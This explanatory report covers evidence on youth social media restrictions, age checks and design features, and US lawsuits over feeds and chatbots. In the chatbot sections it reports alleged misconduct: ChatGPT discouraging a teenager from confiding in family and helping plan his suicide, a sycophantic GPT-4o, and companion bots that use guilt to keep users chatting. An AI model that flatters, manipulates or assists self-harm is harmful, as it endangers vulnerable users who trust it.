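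Bursztyn's team also asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. The average answer was about three-quarters, but the team estimated that only 27% were complying. The researchers expect compliance to fall unless enforcement improves, partly because teenagers see those who comply as less popular. An age limit could solve the problem Haidt describes, in which nobody wants to leave alone, but only if enough teenagers leave at the same time.

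The regulator's survey gives some reason to doubt that prediction. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. If more children believe their friends have left, more may be willing to leave too. But news coverage can change these beliefs, and they may change back if children keep seeing their classmates on Snapchat.

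### Did children's time or wellbeing change?

Some children's online activity seems to have moved to other services. Messaging rose the most, which may be an improvement if feeds are the main concern, since group chats have no recommender system. eSafety reported no clear change in how often children used AI chatbots. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, more adolescents thought they had cut their time with AI companions than increased it. So there is little sign yet that the age limit has pushed children towards chatbots.

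Barnes and colleagues also found that 25% to 39% of participants, depending on age group, thought they were spending more time playing outdoors, while 4% to 9% thought they were spending less. The regulator asked children before and after the law how often they did sport or saw friends in person, and found no change. Asking twice is more reliable, because nobody has to remember how they spent their time three months earlier.

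In the regulator's survey, children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress, wellbeing and self-reported problematic use did not change. When asked directly, 65% said the law had not affected them, 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before the law took effect, 44% had expected a negative effect.

These results can't show whether leaving social media improves wellbeing. Suppose a child who stops using it gains 0.2 SD in wellbeing, roughly what the more optimistic analysis of quitting trials found. The share of children using the restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average gain across all children would be 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.009 SD. A survey of 803 children could not detect an effect that small. The survey also had no comparison group, and its first round was near the end of the Australian school year while its second was in term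 time.

One possible drawback is that, among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33%. Parents may have assumed that the law was working, or children may have started to hide their use. Either way, children may be less likely to tell a parent if they receive a threatening message.

Better evidence should follow. The regulator plans to survey the children again one and two years after the law began. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will measure adolescents' mental health four times.

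Other governments have not waited for those results. In June 2026 the UK announced plans to stop platforms from offering services to under-16s, broadly on the Australian model but with extra restrictions. Stricter checks might well have more effect than Australia's did. Barnes and colleagues cite research that found access to pornography sites in the UK fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. Some of that fall probably came from adults who refused to prove their age. VPN use also rose sharply, so some visits from the UK may not have been counted.

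### How accurate are age checks?

A platform can check a user's age by asking for it, inspecting an identity document or estimating it. Users can easily lie about their age, and many 14-year-olds have no suitable document, so age limits depend heavily on estimation. Software trained on people of known ages predicts a user's age, usually from a selfie, and the platform compares the prediction with its age limit.

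An age check can let in someone who is too young (a false positive) or turn away someone who is old enough (a false negative). In tests for a minimum age of 13, Australia's official Age Assurance Technology Trial found that systems wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds, according to Biometric Update, an industry news site. The example below applies those rates, plus an invented rate for 12-year-olds, to 1,000 children of each age.

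| Age | Should the check let them in? | Error rate | Children wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | 20% (invented) | 200 wrongly let in |
| 13 | Yes | 22% | 220 wrongly turned away |
| 15 | Yes | 6% | 60 wrongly turned away |

The platform could let in fewer 12-year-olds by requiring an estimated age of 15, but it would then turn away many more 13- and 14-year-olds. To reduce both errors, it needs more accurate software or a second check for people near the age limit.

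The trial found that age estimates are unreliable for about two to three years on either side of an age limit. For a limit of 16, that range is about 13 to 19, which includes most of the teenagers who want an account but can't legally have one. Age estimation should therefore be much better at keeping out 10-year-olds than 15-year-olds.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a 15-year-old has an independent 10% chance of passing each check, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, because the face is the same each time, but a user can change the lighting or put on make-up. Limiting attempts would be an easy improvement.

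Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The trial's report reported no significant difference in error rates between skin tones. But a Guardian analysis found that age estimation was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be true, since skin tone is a poor guide to ethnic background.

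### Do time limits work?

China has the longest experience of limiting minors' screen time by law. In 2019 it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play on Chinese accounts. After the 2019 rule, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

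The data came from the games, so the result doesn't depend on players' own reports. But the researchers could not separate minors from adults. If most heavy players were adults, the average might not have shown a real fall among 14-year-olds. Minors may also have played on adults' accounts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy gaming overall than that it had no effect on children. It also did not measure wellbeing.

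TikTok introduced a milder limit in 2023. After 60 minutes in a day, users under 18 have to enter a passcode to continue. Internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, which NPR reported on in 2024, showed that the tool reduced teenagers' average use in tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%.

By contrast, adults in the economists' experiment set their own limits, which they could change only from the next day, and these limits cut their use by 16%. TikTok's passcode lets a teenager continue within seconds. This suggests that making users wait before they can override a limit may matter more than the number of minutes, though the comparison is between adults and teenagers.

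### Do Instagram's Teen Accounts protect teenagers?

In September 2024 Meta began moving under-18s on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict messages from strangers and mute notifications overnight. A year later the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools with academics and campaign groups. They reported in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and only eight worked as described without limitations.

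Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be partly right, because a tester who gets round a filter shows that it can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary teenagers. The later test of teenagers' safety features on four platforms has the same limitation. Meta's claim is about results, which matter more, and the company could support it by publishing night-time use before and after teenagers moved to the new accounts.

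### Experiments that change the design

Researchers have tested several of the features that regulators want to restrict, but mostly on adults.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and political behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment. For three months in 2020, the researchers worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with posts in date order for more than 20,000 adults on each of Facebook and Instagram. These adults spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than those who kept the usual feed. This is good evidence that ranking increases use, though some of the time moved to other apps. The researchers were studying politics, so the experiment does not show whether people felt better.

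In a much smaller study, University of Chicago researchers asked some of 76 Netflix users to turn off autoplay, and those users watched less each day and in shorter sessions. The result may not carry over from television series to feeds of 20-second clips, where stopping means leaving the stream altogether.

Notifications are the only feature discussed here for which researchers measured wellbeing. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz and colleagues (2019) assigned 237 smartphone users in India to different notification settings for two weeks. People who received notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and more in control of their phones. Those who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. California's blocked rule against overnight notifications is closer to batching than to turning notifications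 off entirely, so these results are mildly encouraging for it.

Adding friction also seems to reduce use. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning and colleagues, 2023) studied 280 people who had installed an app that makes them pause before opening a chosen app such as Instagram. They gave up on opening it 36% of the time, and after six weeks they were trying to open it 37% less often. There was no comparison group, and the participants had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, so the effect on a reluctant 14-year-old would probably be smaller.

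These experiments suggest that design affects how long people use a service. They provide much weaker evidence about health, and none focused on minors. The platforms could fill both gaps by turning off autoplay for randomly chosen teenagers and measuring their sleep.

### Limits on chatbots

Chatbot companies have adopted similar measures. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors that November. TikTok's experience suggests that a reminder users can dismiss will have little effect, but a chatbot could deliver it differently, for example by bringing the conversation to a natural end. Character.AI's ban must have reduced use of its own chatbots among the minors it could identify. Researchers would have to follow those users to other apps to find out whether the ban reduced their use of companion chatbots overall.

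OpenAI also predicts users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as under 18, and an adult can then prove their age. This approach misclassifies more adults so that fewer children are treated as adults. It suits a chatbot better than an account ban would, because a misclassified adult gets a restricted service instead of none.

The UK's age limit, the EU's proposed mini accounts and California's daily time limits for children on companion chatbots have not started, so they have no results yet. An evaluation of the California limits would need data from several companies, because otherwise a child who switched to a rival's chatbot would be counted as having cut down.

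## What have US courts and juries decided about harmful design?

On consecutive days in March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its apps, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. In August Meta agreed to pay most US states up to about $17 billion and to restrict minors' use of Instagram and Facebook. Most other cases that came close to trial have settled, so courts have established much less about whether feeds harm teenagers than one might infer from the size of these payments.

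### How plaintiffs get past Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Suppose a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after TikTok shows her hundreds of dieting videos. Her parents can't sue TikTok for failing to remove the videos, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. They have a better chance if they sue over TikTok's own conduct, such as designing weak parental controls or failing to disclose a risk it knew about.

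In 2021 the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a Snapchat filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. The parents of boys who had died in a high-speed car crash said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue, because Snap had made the filter and their claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

Most of the lawsuits over social media rely on negligence. A plaintiff has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. A related claim, failure to warn, applies if a company knew, or should have known, of a danger that users were unlikely to recognise and did not adequately warn them. The plaintiff also has to show that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to her injury, which is difficult if she would have ignored one.

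Warning claims are easier to reconcile with Section 230 than design claims, because a company could have warned parents about compulsive use without removing or reordering posts, whereas a feed's design is hard to separate from the posts by other people that make up almost all of it. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, considered the disputed features individually. She allowed claims about poor age checks, weak parental controls and the lack of tools for limiting one's own time. But she held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the absence of default time limits or overnight blocks.

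Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the parallel cases in California's state courts, ruled more favourably for plaintiffs. In November 2025 she refused to dismiss the first case before trial, leaving a jury to decide whether features such as infinite scroll had caused harm separately from the posts they delivered. Some legal scholars think nobody can separate the harm caused by such features from the harm caused by the posts.

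### K.G.M. v. Meta

The plaintiff in that first case, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, began using YouTube at six, Instagram at nine, Musical.ly (later TikTok) at ten and Snapchat at 11. In 2023, aged 17, she sued the companies behind all four. She said that infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations had made her use compulsive, leading to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, as defendants.

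Both companies disputed causation. Meta attributed her problems to turmoil at home and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media and that its features were not designed to be addictive. It also cited her records, which showed she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average.

To decide the case, jurors had to answer several questions about each company:

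- Was it negligent in how it designed or ran its service?
- Did it know, or should it have known, of a danger to minors, and did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Was its conduct a substantial factor in causing her harm?
- Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud, which California requires for punitive damages?

Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main cause. Jurors could therefore accept much of what Meta said about Kaley's family and still find against the company. Because of Section 230, they were also supposed to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

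On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%, which makes Meta's share $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million.

Judge Kuhl upheld the $6 million verdict in June and denied the companies a new trial, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed the following month, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube joined it within days. If the higher court decides that Section 230 protects infinite scroll or autoplay, it could overturn the verdict without disagreeing with the jury about what happened to Kaley, and many similar claims would become much weaker.

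### What one verdict shows about causation

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it harmed a particular person. The Los Angeles jury decided the second question for one woman. In a civil case, jurors only have to find a claim more likely true than false. Punitive damages require stronger proof of the company's misconduct, but not stronger proof that the app caused the illness.

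Nobody could observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, so the jurors had to infer it from her history, medical records and expert testimony. Another jury might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. It is also unclear from the verdict how much of her harm came from any one feature. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, says the companies' defences are strongest on this point (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*).

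The verdict is consistent with the small average effects that researchers have found in trials of quitting, because an average effect can be small even when a few people are badly harmed. For the same reason, we can infer very little from the verdict about how many other teenagers have had Kaley's experience. It shouldn't be counted as another scientific study, although the documents that came out at the trial are useful to researchers as well as lawyers.

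### What the company documents showed

The lawyers used internal documents mainly to show what the companies wanted and what they knew. The most important evidence about Meta in the Los Angeles trial included the following.

| Evidence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|
| In emails from 2014 and 2015, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set out aims to raise the time people spent on the app by 10% or more | Zuckerberg said that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach |
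| A document estimated that 4 million children under 13 used Instagram in 2015 | Zuckerberg said that Meta removes the underage accounts it finds, and that he wished it had improved its checks sooner |
| An employee compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to "pushers" | Meta accused the plaintiff's lawyers of choosing quotes selectively |
| Internal research found little connection between parents' supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use | Meta's lawyers said the research measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted |
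| Zuckerberg allowed filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, despite warnings from experts | He said the evidence of harm was too weak to justify restricting what people could express |

The emails are strong evidence that Meta once tuned its service to increase use. Zuckerberg's answer concerns what the company does now, and Meta could support that answer by publishing the targets it has set its engineers since then. The remark about drugs is much weaker evidence, because an employee's joke or complaint may reveal what some staff believed but can't show how Instagram affects teenagers' brains.

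Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director whose surveys of Instagram users were discussed earlier, testified in the states' trial that August. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their wellbeing, and described a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that lawyers for the states pressed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that prompted users to take a break. Very few teenagers had turned it on when it was optional. Meta made it a default in 2024, but teenagers could still swipe the prompt away.

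Documents disclosed in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok show that the app's 60-minute prompt did little to reduce use. They also show that the company had worked out that a new user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which could take less than 35 minutes if the videos were short. TikTok said that the published extracts were outdated and taken out of context. The 260-video figure is evidence that TikTok studied how habits form, but it doesn't show that those habits were compulsive, because a company would also want to know when satisfied customers start coming back.

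### New Mexico's two rulings against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 after his investigators set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, which soon attracted sexual messages from adults. The state's claims covered sexual exploitation as well as mental health, so the outcome is not purely a judgement on addictive design.

The New Mexico case against Meta had two stages. In the first, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). This was a civil penalty under a consumer protection law, which allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total reflects how many violations the jury counted rather than the harm to any child.

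In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay an additional $567 million for treatment and prevention (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). In law, a public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), from the New Mexico news site Piñon Post, reports that $420 million of the money is for treatment and that the judge called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis.

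That finding is broader than the one in Los Angeles because it concerns young people across a whole state. It is also harder to reconcile with the research, which hasn't settled how much social media contributed to the rise in teenage distress. But a judge has to decide on the evidence the two sides present and can't wait for a research trial like the one in Bradford to finish.

The Piñon Post reports that Torrez also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems, but the judge refused because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge did require Meta to improve its age checks and to try within two years to build a model that is better at identifying children under 13. Meta said it would appeal.

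A judge in New Mexico imposed a much larger penalty on Meta, but the case was about privacy and the company's handling of hate speech, not addictive design. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

### The settlement with 47 states

The biggest case began in 2023, when 29 states jointly sued Meta in federal court. They accused it of designing features that drove compulsive use, deceiving the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with these states and with others that had brought or were preparing their own claims.

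Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Reports from that week that describe the settlement as awaiting approval are out of date. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) confirms the approval and says most of the terms will last ten years. The terms apply only in the US.

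Some news reports describe a "hard cap" on minors' daily use. It is hard for the teenager, but a parent can lift it.

| Feature on Instagram and Facebook | Starting setting for under-18s | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across both apps | A parent |
| Night-time use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager can turn it off, and a parent can require this |
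| Personalised feed | On | The teenager can choose an unpersonalised feed, and a parent can require this |

Meta will also hide like counts from minors and mute notifications between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., except for direct messages and account alerts. It will prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, stop offering teenagers cosmetic-surgery filters, and pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states.

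The time limit needs reliable age checks, because a 15-year-old with an adult account would not be subject to it. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips report that the agreement sets targets for how often Meta's systems mistake minors for adults, with regular outside audits. When Meta removes a child under 13, it will also check the ages of that child's friends. Béjar, who is generally critical of Meta, called this part "reasonably good" because it measures results instead of effort.

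Béjar and other critics are less satisfied with the rules for the feed. Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, was disappointed that Meta doesn't have to turn recommendation algorithms off by default. Few teenagers used Instagram's break prompts until they became the default, which supports that complaint. But the states might not have won more at trial. The settlement includes default time limits and overnight blocks, which a court might not have been able to order, because the same judge ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims about both.

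The limit's effect will depend on how many teenagers spend more than two hours a day on Meta's apps. The market forecast cited at the start put US teenagers' average well below that even on TikTok, the platform they use most, so the limit will probably affect a minority, who are also the teenagers most likely to struggle with their use. The limit should work better than TikTok's passcode, which a teenager can enter alone, though many parents may agree to more time when asked.

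#### How much Meta will pay

Accounts of the total Meta is to pay range from $17 billion to $18 billion. Meta puts it at about $18 billion over ten years and says that only $12.7 billion of this is certain. The certain part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $201 billion in revenue that Ortutay reports for 2025. *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) also puts the guaranteed part at more than $12 billion.

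Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt a one-hour daily limit, overnight blocks and age checks. The limit on Meta's own apps would then also fall to one hour. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This claim serves the company's interests, but it also matches what happened when people left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation trials. The condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's two main rivals, and if the states succeed, the limits could become more effective.

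The trial ended before Zuckerberg testified and before the jury could decide any of the states' claims, so the judge's approval doesn't mean that the states proved them.

### Test cases that never reached a jury

Bansal reports that California's state courts have grouped together more than 3,000 social media cases, and the federal courts a similar number. No court could try them all, so judges select a few bellwether cases for trial. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that these trials are meant to show whether the other claims are likely to succeed and what each is worth.

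If ten bellwether cases went to trial and plaintiffs won $6 million in each of four, the average case would be worth $2.4 million, and 3,000 similar cases would be worth about $7.2 billion. With only one verdict, the range of possible values is far too wide for such a calculation to mean much.

The individual cases chosen after K.G.M. have not supplied the missing information.

| Case | Outcome |
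|---|---|
| A Florida teenager, due for trial in July 2026 | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
| S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18, due for a joint trial in the autumn | TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta in late October and Snap on 2 November |
| The first school district chosen for trial | Settled with all the companies |

According to Claims Journal, S.J. and K.D.B. said they started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun. The terms of both plaintiffs' settlements are confidential.

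Campaigners read the settlements as a sign that the companies fear what their documents would reveal. Dickinson suggests instead that the companies are unpopular and would rather settle cases they might win than risk an enormous verdict. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a settlement is not evidence that an app caused someone's illness, because it can be rational to pay even when the chance of losing is modest.

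School districts are seeking the cost of dealing with pupils' compulsive use, such as extra counsellors and lost teaching time, so they have to show an effect on a whole school population. Almost 800 districts had sued by the spring of 2026. A trial would have tested whether they can separate the effect of social media from everything else that makes pupils anxious or distracted, but the first settlement postponed that test. The states' deal didn't cover the other districts or many parents, so their cases continue, according to the local news site Livermore Vine.

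States are still making separate deals with other companies. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million, Bansal reports.

### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that "another" provider supplied. It defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Users make the videos that TikTok recommends, but OpenAI's model generates ChatGPT's replies to a teenager, so OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating them and probably can't claim that someone else did. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a 2023 hearing, when he remarked that AI can go beyond selecting content to generating it.

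A company could reply that its model only recombines other people's text and responds to what the user types. That argument is weak for most conversations, because the chatbot's exact sentences appear in neither the training data nor the user's messages. It would be stronger if a chatbot quoted a web page word for word. Character.AI could also point out that users write many of its personas, but its model still generates their replies.

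If a company can't use Section 230, it can still argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's replies. Character.AI made that argument in the first major case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed their technology. She alleged that the company had released a dangerous product to children, made its characters seem like real people and failed to warn parents.

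In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression in the same sense as a film or novel, which expresses something its author chose to say. But she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, which left part of the First Amendment defence open.

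On product liability, she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for any claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The social media cases draw a similar distinction between features and posts. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a tendency to flatter users or express love is part of the design and also consists of words.

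At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI had contributed to Sewell's death, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the best-developed case, so no jury considered causation in it and no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning.

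### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. They blamed the design of GPT-4o, including its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with him, and alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release the model sooner. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

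OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family pointed out that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations had continued. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between, so the number of good responses is a weak defence if the bad ones were serious enough.

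Shortly after Adam's death became public, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission could help the family show that the company knew, or should have known, of the risk, but they would also need to show that it knew before he died.

In an amended complaint, the family alleged that OpenAI relaxed its rules in 2024 so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them. The family sees this as putting engagement ahead of safety. There is also a reasonable clinical argument for the change, since a distressed teenager may feel rejected if a chatbot abruptly refuses to talk. Internal messages from the time could show which reason mattered to the people who made the change. A safer design might have kept talking while refusing any dangerous help and trying to involve a person the teenager trusted.

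Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, most of them about adults. Some plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, and others that it had reinforced delusions. As in the social media cases, each plaintiff has to prove what happened to one person, but reading a complete chat log is much easier than reconstructing years of scrolling.

### State lawsuits over chatbots

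State attorneys general can sue for deception or unfair business practices, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a product harmed a particular person. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, partly over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The state alleged that Snap had released it to minors without adequate testing and had misled users about its safety. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing it of presenting its chatbots as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

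New Mexico's case against Meta suggests how such suits could succeed. The jury could impose penalties for misleading statements without deciding how much any child had suffered. A company that promises parents its companion chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old may therefore face liability for that promise, even before researchers have established how the chatbot affects children.

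## Should these harms be treated as product-safety problems?

Product-safety rules suit chatbots better than feeds, and individual features better than whole apps. They are also easier to justify when a regulator uses them to require a cheap fix than when a teenager uses them to sue for damages, because the teenager has to prove that the design made her ill.

### What would product-safety rules require?

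In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. George Mason University (2026) lists the commission's main tasks as coordinating recalls, evaluating complaints, developing safety standards and researching injuries. A similar system for feeds and chatbots would probably include five duties.

| Duty | Example for a feed or chatbot |
|---|---|
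| Test before release | Check whether a new ranking formula increases minors' use after midnight |
| Fix known hazards | Change a feature once the company's own data show that it harms users |
| Report incidents | Tell a regulator when a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm |
| Recall | Withdraw an unsafe feature or model from all users |
| Pay for defects | Compensate people whom an unsafe design has injured |

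Feeds and chatbots would be much easier to recall than physical goods. A toaster company has to find its customers and persuade them to return their toasters, whereas OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone within about four days of its full release.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a security flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A chatbot company could report a dangerous conversation in much the same way. It's less clear what a feed company would report when a child gradually loses sleep over six months, because there is no single incident.

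### When is a design defective?

A manufacturing defect affects individual items, such as one bicycle with a cracked frame, while a design defect affects every item because the plan itself is unsafe.

California's definition comes from the case of Ray Barker, a construction worker whom falling timber injured as he jumped from a lifting machine. He said the machine should have had stabilising arms, a seat belt and a roll bar. Writing for the state's Supreme Court, Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests:

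- **Consumer expectations:** the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way.
- **Risk-utility:** the benefits of the design don't outweigh its risks.

Many people now expect feeds to be hard to put down, so a feed might pass the first test because of its bad reputation. The second test avoids this problem by asking jurors to consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and what consumers would lose.

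In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs in other states have to prove more. Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, a plaintiff usually has to show that a practical alternative existed. The alternative must also be safer overall, so it isn't enough that it would have prevented her own injury.

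The result also depends on which costs and benefits jurors weigh. Instagram as a whole has large benefits, including contact with friends, and almost any single feature would look acceptable if its harms were weighed against all of them. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a survey of appeals court decisions, argues that jurors should weigh only the costs and benefits of the disputed feature.

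### Infinite scroll and a companion that pleads

The table applies the risk-utility test to two features described earlier.

| | Infinite scroll for a 14-year-old | A companion that pleads when the user leaves |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | Possibly serious for those who lose sleep, but nobody has measured this feature's effect on teenagers | Small for most adults in a single chat; unknown for a dependent child |
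| What use would a safer design lose? | Some convenience | Very little, apart from drama that some users may enjoy |
| Does a safer design exist? | Probably: a stopping point after a set number of posts | Yes: a friendly goodbye |

Even a rare harm can outweigh a small convenience. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each watch 100 videos a night, and the app makes them tap a button after every 20. If each tap takes two seconds, the five taps take the group about 2.8 hours. If the button leads 50 of them to go to sleep half an hour earlier, the group gains 25 hours of sleep. On these invented figures, the button is worthwhile if it works for six of the 1,000. The calculation assumes that a second of tapping matters as much as a second of sleep, and leaves out the loss to anyone who stops early but would have been happy to continue.

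The weak point is whether the button would work. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, and a button that takes one tap might do no better. Under New Jersey's approach, a plaintiff without access to TikTok's data could easily fail to prove that the button would work. In California the company would have to justify the feature, but only after the plaintiff had shown that infinite scroll, rather than something else about the app, had caused her injury.

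The company might also count lost advertising revenue as a cost of the safer design. That would be hard to accept when the revenue comes from time users didn't want to spend, because the harm would then help justify the feature that caused it.

Companion chatbots that plead with users to stay are an easier case. In the experiment on goodbyes, messages that used guilt or pressure kept adults chatting only slightly longer, but they did almost nothing for the user. Flourish never gave a manipulative reply in the tests, so a companion can say goodbye without one. The pleading therefore probably fails the product-safety test, even though its measured risk is small. A lawsuit over it might still fail, because a court can't award much for an extra minute of conversation, but a regulator could require companies to remove it.

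### What the EU's new liability law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

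Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers free products, but it excludes information, such as the contents of media files, and services "as such". A court could therefore treat TikTok's autoplay as software and its videos as information. TikTok could argue that it provides a service, and courts will have to decide the boundary between a product and a service.

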